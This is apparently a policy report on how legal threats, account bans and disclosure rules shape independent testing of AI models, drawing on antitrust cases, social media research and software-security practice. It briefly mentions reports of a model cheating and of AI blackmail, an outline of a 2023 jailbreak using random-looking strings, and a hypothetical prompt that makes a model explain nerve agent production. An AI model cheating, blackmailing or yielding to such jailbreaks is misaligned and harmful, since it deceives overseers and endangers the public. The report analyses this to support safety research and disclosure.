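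The three companies have not made public exactly what they share. If they exchange descriptions of suspicious behavior, each can still investigate its own customers. But if they exchange names, a laboratory that one company wrongly suspects could lose access to all three companies' models. No such case has become public, but laboratories that run cross-model evaluations are the most likely to trigger a warning, because they send the same unusual prompts to every company.

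### Could a pact of silence break antitrust law?

Competitors may usually decide for themselves whether to publish criticism of one another, but an agreement not to publish it could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Section 1 of the act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. There is no public evidence that AI developers have made such an agreement.

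In the closest Supreme Court precedent, members of the Indiana Federation of Dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted them to judge whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for care patients needed. In 1986 the Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the agreement was unlawful. Competitors could not jointly withhold information customers wanted merely because they expected the customers to use it badly. AI developers that agreed to suppress failure rates because the public might misunderstand them would be making much the same argument.

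AI developers would have a better antitrust defense if they agreed on how to publish findings about one another than if they agreed on whether to publish them. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a closer look at a professional body's advertising restrictions because they might have prevented misleading claims. A rule that comparisons must state the model version, the number of prompts and the margin of error would give customers more information. A short delay while a rival fixes a flaw that criminals could exploit might also be justified. A rule that members need each other's consent before publishing would be much harder to justify.

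In a more recent European case, the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million in April 2025 over a cartel concerning the recycling of old vehicles. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to advertise how much of their cars could be recycled, so that buyers would not choose between them on that basis. The UK's competition authority fined several of the same companies. Buyers could similarly use safety scores to choose between AI models, and even an unwritten agreement between developers not to mention those scores would carry similar risks.

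In the US, it is generally lawful for AI developers to withhold adverse findings about each other's models if they haven't agreed to do so. If two developers each keep quiet because they expect the other to retaliate, customers lose the same information as they would under an agreement, but antitrust law probably offers no remedy. Courts look for evidence that the companies coordinated, such as messages or promises, which is one reason for lawyers to attend any regular call between rivals about safety.

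Antitrust law could also apply to joint action against testers. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information about customers who were cheating them, which supports letting AI developers warn one another about fraudulent accounts. An agreement among developers to refuse a particular customer is riskier, especially if the customer is a competitor or an evaluator whose results they dislike. Each developer would be safer deciding on its own what to do about the account.

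OpenAI does not think it needs an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the work to cooperation between airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He is probably right about ordinary exchanges of information on hazards, but a court could disagree. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, the exemption would protect companies that tell each other about a danger, but it does not appear to permit them to keep that danger from their customers.

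## How much research is deterred, and what is lost?

Most of the evidence for a chilling effect on AI testing comes from people who tested anyway. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues compiled informal discussions among themselves and fellow evaluators. Researchers worried about losing accounts they needed for other work. Many waited to see what happened to the first team to try something, then copied its methods. Some were unsure what they could safely publish and shared their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues also warned that researchers had an incentive to study less shocking material, such as harmful text rather than images. These habits would distort research even if the number of papers stayed the same.

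Most of the research the group knew of concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. People can run Llama on their own machines without an account that Meta could ban, so its popularity fits the theory that testers avoid companies that can ban them. OpenAI can ban testers, so the amount of research on its models doesn't fit the theory, although according to the paper OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly.

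Enforcement was sometimes strict. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell what the researchers were testing or whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions. It did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without explanation while Southen was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney obstructed the research but did not deter it, since Southen kept going and published the results.

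Longpre and colleagues said their sample was skewed because it left out people who had been too worried to start, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. But they were also campaigning for safe harbors, which gave them a reason to collect complaints. They did not count abandoned projects, so their paper shows that the fear existed but not how much research it stopped.

### Bans and obstacles since 2024

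The public record for 2025 and 2026 also contains little evidence of how much research is deterred. Henderson and Lemley reported legal threats against researchers without naming anyone, and nobody appears to have surveyed AI testers about projects they gave up.

Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether the chatbots give in to users who, for example, keep playing down their chest pain. The team created simulated users with different locations, browsing histories and beliefs, and turned questionnaires about attitudes to vaccination into long conversations. It published *Testing the Black Box*, an account of five obstacles the study ran into, instead of a comparison of chatbots.

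Only one of the five obstacles had much to do with rules. Terms of service, rate limits and bot-detection software restricted large-scale testing through the browser, and the API might have left out the personalization that the team wanted to study. The other obstacles were scientific. For instance, the researchers could not tell which facts about a user affected the answers, and the models changed without a visible version number. A promise not to sue or suspend the team would not have solved those problems. The paper does not mention a suspension or threat against the team.

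Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million account bans between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025, according to the previous year's edition. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals, up from about 3% a year earlier. The higher percentage could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

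Anthropic does not count researchers separately. If one in 1,000 of the restored accounts belonged to someone testing Claude, the company would have wrongly banned 42 testers in six months, but the true share could be far higher or lower. A mistaken ban can cut someone off from more than one product. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security worker who blogs as chasepd describes losing access to both the Claude app and the API, and being unable to reuse the same phone number for a new account. The blogger was using Claude for security work, not testing it, and Anthropic's side of the story is not public.

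### Adverse findings that appear anyway

Unflattering results about named models appear often, which suggests that developers are not suppressing criticism effectively. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

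The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, answers 36 wrongly and declines to answer the other 24 has a rate of 60%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. In October the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though it did not run all the models at the same effort setting.

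A reader could easily miss the November figures, because the article mostly praised OpenAI and gave the guess rates in a caption near the end. Guessing also has little effect on a model's overall rank, since it makes up only 5% of the firm's main index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Still, the figures are public and the models are named. A week earlier the firm had announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on a new benchmark, but it continued to rank Google's best models below those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

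Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) were much blunter in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They named GPT-6.2 Astra the overall winner but called it "bad" at software engineering, and they described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as "still overrated". There is no public sign that any developer retaliated against Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis or these reviewers.

### What the published results leave out

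These results mostly measure how well models do useful work. Developers have good reasons to tolerate such tests, since they quote the favorable scores themselves, and OpenAI's policies expressly permit benchmarking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the firm's main index, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None measures how often a model agrees to a dangerous request. Kan and colleagues used a benchmark that includes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but they chose those fields because they expected advanced AI to have the greatest impact there. The examples are therefore good evidence that testers can publish poor comparative scores, but much weaker evidence that they can publish findings about unsafe behavior, which the university in the invented example wants to measure.

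Researchers also publish findings about unsafe behavior, so the terms of service haven't stopped safety testing altogether. Longpre and colleagues cited more than a dozen papers that had found ways around the safeguards of released models. More recent reports of unsafe behavior include METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and Anthropic's study of blackmail.

But METR worked under an agreement with the developer, and Anthropic is a large company with its own lawyers, while a graduate student has neither advantage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators privileges like those of employees inside their laboratories. That should produce more findings from the evaluators they invite,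 but it will not help people who want to test the public product uninvited.

A count of published papers can't show how much research was deterred. If 200 teams plan safety tests and 40 give up out of fear, 160 papers appear, the same number as if only 160 teams had planned tests and all had finished.

The loss also depends on which teams give up. Several groups will probably discover a common failure in a popular chatbot, so losing one of them may delay public disclosure by only a few weeks. But if the only team testing a model's medical advice in Amharic drops out, errors in that advice may go unnoticed for years.

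### What happened to social media research?

Social media researchers have faced similar pressure for longer, and their experience is better documented. In 2020 New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each one. In October, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) demanded that the university end the project. The researchers refused, and in August 2021 the company disabled their accounts.

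Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission publicly replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. By then the closures had also cut the team off from Facebook data it used for other projects, including work on vaccine misinformation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that researchers who rely on a company's official data for one study may hesitate to publish another that used data collected without the company's approval, for fear of losing access.

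The NYU team was obstructed but not deterred. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, ended a study of Instagram's algorithm in 2021 after a meeting with Facebook that it took as a threat. It said it could not risk a lawsuit against such a rich company. Facebook denied threatening to sue. The case is known only because AlgorithmWatch chose to publicize it.

The best count of abandoned projects comes from a 2023 survey about X. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran it at the request of Reuters, and Reuters reporter Dang published the results. The 167 respondents reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that were continuing. The survey went out about two months after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and 104 respondents (62%) were concerned about possible legal action.

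According to Dang, most respondents said they canceled or paused their studies because of changes to X's API. X had ended free academic access and was charging up to $42,000 a month. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* reports that most of the affected researchers cited fear of being sued. That doesn't show that fear of lawsuits stopped more than 100 studies, because researchers who feared a lawsuit may still have abandoned their projects over the price of the data.

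Fear of legal action affected some research. One researcher studying how people on X discussed rape moved the work to another platform, partly because of legal risk. Judge Breyer thought X had sued the center partly "to dissuade others". The survey went to the coalition's members and academic mailing lists, and people whose projects had been ruined had more reason to answer. Its percentages may therefore not hold for researchers in general.

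The comparison is somewhat reassuring for AI testers. AI developers sell API access to almost anyone, and 1,000 prompts usually cost little, so the main obstacle on X hardly exists for a test as small as the university's. The NYU case is the more relevant warning, because an AI developer can also close an account that a laboratory needs for all its other work.

### What naming companies achieved

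The effects of published findings help show what is lost when research is deterred. The best-documented case in AI began with *Gender Shades*, a study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that classifies faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of members of parliament, well balanced by gender and skin tone, and in May 2017 tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. In December they sent the companies a copy of the paper that named none of them, and they published the names in February 2018.

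Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and a small company, Kairos. In the table below, the gap is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In 2018 every product did worst on darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in first study | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
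|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months and narrowed the gap. Raji and Buolamwini thought naming several competitors at once helped, because a company that did nothing would look worse than the others. DeWitt drew a similar lesson from database testing.

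Not all the companies accepted the results. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an old version of its software, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't excuse a 31-point gap in a product Amazon was selling. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software for a year. The suspension followed mass protests over police racism, so the audit was only part of the reason for it.

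The study can't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have started out worse and improved just as much. The researchers had not picked the named companies at random, and five companies are too few to rule out coincidence. The named companies may also have been working on new versions already, as the whole industry was improving. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own earlier study. Even so, the publicity probably helped, given the timing and size of the improvements and that IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

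The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, mostly on a different task: checking whether two photographs show the same person. Some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Companies seem to fix what a public test measures, so if nobody dares to run a test, the flaws it would have found may go unfixed.

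The auditors had worried about terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To reduce the risk, they used the companies' APIs as an ordinary software developer would, submitting photographs and recording the answers. A laboratory measuring how often a chatbot explains how to make poison can't reduce its risk this way, because the prompts themselves may break the rules.

### How could anyone measure deterrence?

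Deterred research is hard to count because people who abandon a project rarely announce it, and those who never start may not think of themselves as deterred. Software security had the same problem, and the first qualitative study of its researchers' experiences of legal risk appeared only in 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*. For AI, a survey like the one about X would be a cheap start if it had separate questions about what people feared and why they stopped.

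A better survey would start from planned projects instead of volunteers. Universities keep records of grant applications, ethics reviews and requests for legal advice, many of which were created before a team abandoned its project. Researchers could draw a random sample of planned AI evaluations from those records, see which ones led to a publication, and ask the other teams what happened. This would include projects that a professor dropped after private advice from a university lawyer, but it would miss hobbyists and anyone who gave up before filing any paperwork.

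Researchers can also estimate the effect by studying changes in company policy. Suppose Model X's developer promises not to suspend safety testers, and independent safety papers about Model X rise from 40 a year to 60. If Model Y's developer makes no such promise and papers about Model Y rise from 40 to 50 over the same period, the promise might account for the extra 10 papers about Model X. But Model X might instead have become more popular, so a convincing study would need several companies that changed their rules at different times.

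An experiment would give the clearest answer. A developer could invite 200 teams to register safety tests they had already planned, then choose 100 at random to receive written permission immediately. The others would keep the ordinary terms for a year. If 80 teams with permission published their results and only 60 of the others did, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The developer would have to give both groups the same models, credits and technical help to keep the comparison fair.

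Even this experiment would probably underestimate deterrence, because the most frightened researchers would not register their plans with the company they wanted to test. A university or a funder could run the registration and keep the names of the second group from the developer. Even without an experiment, developers could ask people who appeal a ban whether they were doing research, then publish how many say yes and how many get their accounts back.

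## What did software security learn about publishing flaws?

Software companies used to threaten or sue researchers who planned to reveal flaws in their products. Many companies now invite such reports, and the two sides mostly argue about how long researchers should wait before publishing. AI testers and developers often borrow the customs that grew out of those disputes, but these suit some adverse findings much better than others.

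### From lawsuits to deadlines

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to defeat the copy protection it was considering for digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that broke most of it and planned to explain how at a workshop in April 2001. The recording industry's trade association sent a warning letter (Oppenheim, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, 2001) to Felten, Princeton officials and the workshop's organizer. The researchers withdrew their paper. Their lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the researchers had to change it drastically or they, their institutions and the workshop would all face litigation (EFF, 2001).

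Felten's team then sued the industry to establish its right to publish. The industry withdrew its threat and promised not to sue over a presentation at another conference that August, according to EFF (2002). It also asked the judge to dismiss the case because no threat remained, as Linux Today reported. The judge dismissed it, and no court ever decided whether the paper was lawful.

Michael Lynn, who worked for Internet Security Systems, found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which direct internet traffic. His employer withdrew his talk from the 2005 Black Hat security conference under pressure from Cisco, and the organizers let Cisco employees tear the ten-page presentation out of the printed proceedings, according to The Register (2005). Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and his former employer sued him and the conference for copyright infringement, misappropriation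 of trade secrets and breach of contract, eWeek reported.

Lynn settled within about a day and accepted a permanent court order. Cisco said it objected to how he had disclosed the flaw, not to his finding it. The company had already fixed the flaw in versions released since April, according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*. LinuxSecurity (2005) reported that more than half a dozen websites had copies of the talk within days. But the conference's founder was still dealing with lawyers three months later, according to Black Hat.

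In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets. The transit agency sued and asked for an order barring them from even "publicly stating or indicating" that someone had compromised the system's security. On a Saturday, a judge issued an emergency order aimed at information that would help others get around the system, according to the Digital Media Law Project. The students canceled the talk, although everyone at the conference already had their slides, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper.

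Ten days later another judge lifted the order. EFF reported that he found the agency unlikely to win its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and refused to silence the students for the five months the agency said it needed for repairs. According to news headlines collected on a defendant's page about *MBTA v. Anderson*, the case settled that December and the students then helped the agency secure its fare system.

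Volkswagen had more success in England, where in June 2013 the High Court temporarily barred three researchers at British and Dutch universities from publishing key sections of their paper. They had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a cipher in the chips that stop a car from starting without its own key. According to Bitdefender, they had told the chip's maker in 2012 and Volkswagen in May 2013. The judge recognized "the high value of academic free speech" but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars, according to Communications of the ACM. *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (Satter, 2013) reports that the University of Birmingham said it was disappointed but would defer publication.

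The conference organizer USENIX finally published the paper in 2015, with one sentence removed. The researchers had worked out the cipher from a program that had been on the internet since 2009, so criminals could have studied it for four years before the court acted.

These organizations delayed publication or made it expensive, but none kept its flaw secret for good. How the researchers got their information seems to have mattered a great deal. Lynn's former employer sued him over work he had done as an employee, and an evaluator under contract with an AI developer could face similar legal risk. The university in the invented example is more like the Boston students, who had studied a system anyone could use.

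### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a security flaw today normally follows these steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and gives a planned publication date.
2. The maker checks the report and prepares a fix, sometimes with the researcher's help.
3. If the maker does not respond, the researcher can ask an outside coordinator to step in, or can give notice and publish alone.
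4. The maker releases the fix, and the maker or coordinator records the flaw in CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details.

The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, announced in October 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows more time if the fix requires a change to a technical standard, and less if attackers are already using the flaw. A maker that disagrees with the assessment can have its own statement published too, but cannot block publication.

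Google came to a similar view through experience. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let makers choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) recalled in an FAQ, last updated in July 2025, that many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. A maker that controls the date has little reason to hurry, because its customers bear the risk without knowing about it. Meanwhile, attackers may find the same flaw. A deadline the maker can't veto gives it a reason to act sooner.

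Project Zero's disclosure deadline is 90 days. Until November 13, 2026, it allowed another 30 days for customers to install a fix. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. AI has also greatly increased the number of flaws Project Zero finds, which leaves less time to negotiate over each one.

Anthropic made a similar change for flaws it finds in other people's software. It argued in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

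| Organization | Deadline in early December 2026 | Announced change | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None in its policy | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 1, 2027: 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws, 45 days for others | 7 days |

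Not everyone wants shorter deadlines. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organization and that less time would not help. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process based on people and trust. Makers warned Project Zero that an aggressive deadline might cause the flaws it reports to be fixed before more severe ones, or lead some companies to stop trying to meet it. Partly for that reason, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages. Anthropic has not always enforced its 90-day deadline. In November, after the deadline had passed, it gave the maintainers of some software with serious flaws another 30 days.

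### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Project Zero reports that between February 2015 and July 2025 it tracked 1,927 flaws under a policy that gave makers 90 days to fix each one, with a possible 14-day extension. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, before users could get a fix. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

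These figures show that most companies can meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline caused the improvement, because Project Zero was judging its own policy and had no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other fixes.

A 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang provides more independent evidence. It used data from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly software makers released fixes with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, it would raise a 2% daily chance of a fix to about 5%, cutting the average wait from 50 days to 20. The study was observational, so the flaws that became public may have differed from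 the others in ways that also affected how fast companies fixed them.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can also help attackers. In 2025 Project Zero argued that the effect was small, because anyone skilled enough to turn its reports into a reliable attack could usually build a similar one without them. AI has weakened that argument by making attacks easier to build. Silvanovich now defends publishing more on the grounds that attackers may find the flaw themselves while everyone else waits.

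### Bug bounties and standard safe harbors

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995. A company offering a bounty lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. The list gives researchers clear permission to test, and their reports give the company early warning of flaws.

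Many bounty programs also require researchers to wait for the company's permission before publishing, and some private ones require complete confidentiality, so a bounty can pay for silence as well as for a report. Researchers who care most about publishing should read those terms before accepting the money.

Many programs also contain a safe harbor. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, offers a free template, and HackerOne has a standard version for its customers. In a typical safe harbor, the company authorizes research that follows its policy, promises not to sue over it, and waives any terms of service that conflict with the policy. It may also promise that if someone else sues the researcher, it will tell the court that the researcher followed the policy.

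A company that declares security research authorized gives testers more legal protection than one that only promises not to sue, because the owner's permission removes much of the basis for a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a company can authorize tests only of systems it controls, and testers who exceed the stated limits lose the protection.

### What researchers fear, and which laws help

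In December 2016 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that later supported an AI exemption from section 1201, published a survey of security researchers by a working group it had convened. Of the researchers surveyed, 92% generally practiced some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company. 70% expected the company to keep them informed, and only 15% expected payment.

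A legal threat can therefore deprive a company of a warning, because a worried researcher may say nothing or publish anonymously without telling the company first. The survey asked people what might deter them, not how many reports they had abandoned, and its respondents were self-selected. It also predates the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research.

Some European countries have since put protection into law. Since 2023, Belgium has let people look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, provided they have no fraudulent or harmful intent. They must do no more than necessary and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. Under the 2024 version of the rules, they must send a first report within 24 hours. They also need the center's consent before they publish.

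Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The protection excludes methods such as phishing and attacks that overload a system, and researchers have ten days after the fix to delete any data they obtained. They must not seek any economic benefit beyond their normal professional pay. France's 2016 law is narrower, protecting people who report in good faith only to the national cybersecurity agency, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

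These laws support finding and reporting flaws more than publishing them. Belgium's law removes the company's veto over publication but gives a similar one to a public body. None of the three laws clearly covers a chatbot's failure rate, which is not a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. Portugal's limit on economic benefit could also be a problem for Model Y's developer, which could gain customers from an adverse finding about Model X.

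Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no specific defense for good-faith research. In February 2026 the opposition proposed requiring a review of whether such a defense was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May the government said it would update the Act through a National Security Bill. In its briefing notes, it promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

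Experts have warned that the planned defense might protect only a small section of researchers, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*. The reform would also give the police new powers to restrict people suspected of hacking. Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, that those powers were due in late 2027 or early 2028. The defense for researchers may well take until then too.

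Campaigners elsewhere are still asking for legal changes. In August 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) called for reform of German hacking law on behalf of the country's main computer science society. That month, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reported that none of ten US state bills on advanced AI contained a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI in their work.

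### Which AI findings resemble a security flaw?

Suppose the university discovers that adding a particular sentence to a prompt always makes Model X explain how to produce a nerve agent. Coordinated disclosure suits this flaw well because it is specific and exploitable, and the developer can probably block the sentence within days. Publishing the sentence immediately would help criminals, and a publication deadline would stop the developer from leaving it unblocked indefinitely.

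A general tendency is harder to fit into this system. The university could give Model X's developer all 1,000 prompts and wait 90 days. The developer might train the model to refuse them all, and repeating the test would then show no failures. But a new set of 1,000 prompts might still produce 110 failures, and it would be hard to say whether the developer had fixed anything.

Project Zero has a milder version of this problem. Its staff often exchanged several messages with a software maker before agreeing whether a flaw was fixed. Under its new policy, publication no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. Project Zero also publishes the details when a maker says it will not issue a fix. If Model X's developer doesn't know when it expects to reduce the model's failure rate, the university has little reason to delay publication.

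The Volkswagen case is a warning against applying that too broadly. The company couldn't repair millions of cars with a quick download, and the details might have helped thieves. Yet the paper eventually appeared with only one sentence missing, which suggests the researchers could have published much of it earlier.

Deciding when to publish is harder when several developers' models share a flaw. In 2017 Project Zero reported Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that affected processors from several makers. It allowed 216 days before publication because so many companies had to prepare fixes. A jailbreak that works on ten developers' models could need similar coordination, and every company that learned of it could leak it. Developers of open-weight models also can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If the university waited until all ten developers were ready, customers of the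 other nine wouldn't find out about the flaw until the slowest was ready.

In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions showed that strings of random-looking text could make models from several companies answer harmful requests. Before publishing, the team told the companies that hosted the models about the attack. It expected some of the exact strings to stop working, but saw no clear way to remove the underlying weakness. The advance notice was useful for blocking particular strings, but a longer embargo would have done little about the weakness and would have delayed other researchers who might help with it.

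### What would an embargo on a ranking protect?

The result that Model X failed 12% of the time and Model Y 3% contains no working attack. Criminals could use it to choose which model to try first, but they could learn the same thing by trying both. Even in software security, researchers may name a product before its maker has fixed a flaw. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publish basic information about each flaw within about a week of reporting it. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that information includes the maker, the product and the date. The team reasons that attackers learn little from this, since all complex software contains vulnerabilities.

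A failure rate reveals more than such a notice, but it is much closer to a warning than to instructions. The Boston transit agency tried to suppress both the warning and the instructions, but the judge's emergency order concentrated on the instructions. A laboratory can likewise publish the ranking immediately and withhold the dangerous prompts.

Waiting also hurts customers, who need the ranking while they are choosing a model. If Model X's developer releases a new version every three months, a 90-day embargo would hide the result until the tested version was about to be replaced. The developer could then dismiss the result as out of date.

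A few days' notice would still let Model X's developer correct factual mistakes in the findings, such as a test of the wrong version. After the developer has checked the facts, an embargo mostly protects its sales.

### What Project Zero shows about competitors

Google's Project Zero publishes flaws in the products of competitors, including Microsoft and Apple. In January 2015 it revealed a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. A Microsoft manager complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha". The following month Google introduced a 14-day extension to its disclosure deadline for any software maker that had a fix nearly ready, but it did not give Microsoft a veto over publication.

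Google has taken several steps that make its motives easier to trust. Project Zero applies the same rules to Google's own products, and normally keeps its reports on other companies' software from the rest of Google until publication. It publicly records exceptions to those rules, and counts only five in 12 years. A competitor that publishes under a rule it announced beforehand is much harder to accuse of choosing the date to hurt a rival.

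Project Zero still chooses which products to examine. This matters less for a security flaw than for a ranking, because the maker can usually reproduce the flaw whatever the finder's motives. A ranking depends much more on the tester's choices. Suppose Model Y's developer published every comparison exactly 30 days after finishing it. It could not time a bad result to spoil Model X's launch, but it could still pick 1,000 prompts that its own model handled well.

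## What do safe harbors for AI testing promise?

Companies that run bug bounty programs usually tell security researchers what they may test and promise not to sue them for it. AI testers have asked for a similar promise that also covers testing for harmful output, but developers have so far granted only part of it. The broadest commitment now in force comes from an EU code of practice, and it probably protects only testers the developer has chosen.

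### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal and a technical safe harbor for developers to adopt voluntarily. Both would cover research into any behavior of an AI system, including output that the developer's usage policy forbids.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would make the usual promises of a security safe harbor to anyone who does good-faith AI research and follows its disclosure policy. It would not threaten or sue them under hacking law, section 1201 or its terms of service, and it would waive conflicting terms for the research. In the invented example, the waiver would matter most, because Model X's developer could not sue the university for breaking a ban on safety testing that the developer had waived.

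Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would offer researchers access through an independent, transparent and timely review, let them appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It would also promise not to limit research because the findings might be against its interests, which protects adverse findings more directly than anything else in the proposal. "Reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee, so an automatic filter might still suspend a researcher's account, which a person would then have to restore.

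In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, and would not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data. If they came across other people's data, they would stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete their copies. They would report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The university could meet these duties, but it is unclear how the last one applies to a failure rate. On a natural reading, the university would have to withhold a trick prompt for 90 days but could publish the 12% figure immediately. But a developer might argue that the figure is also a detail of a vulnerability.

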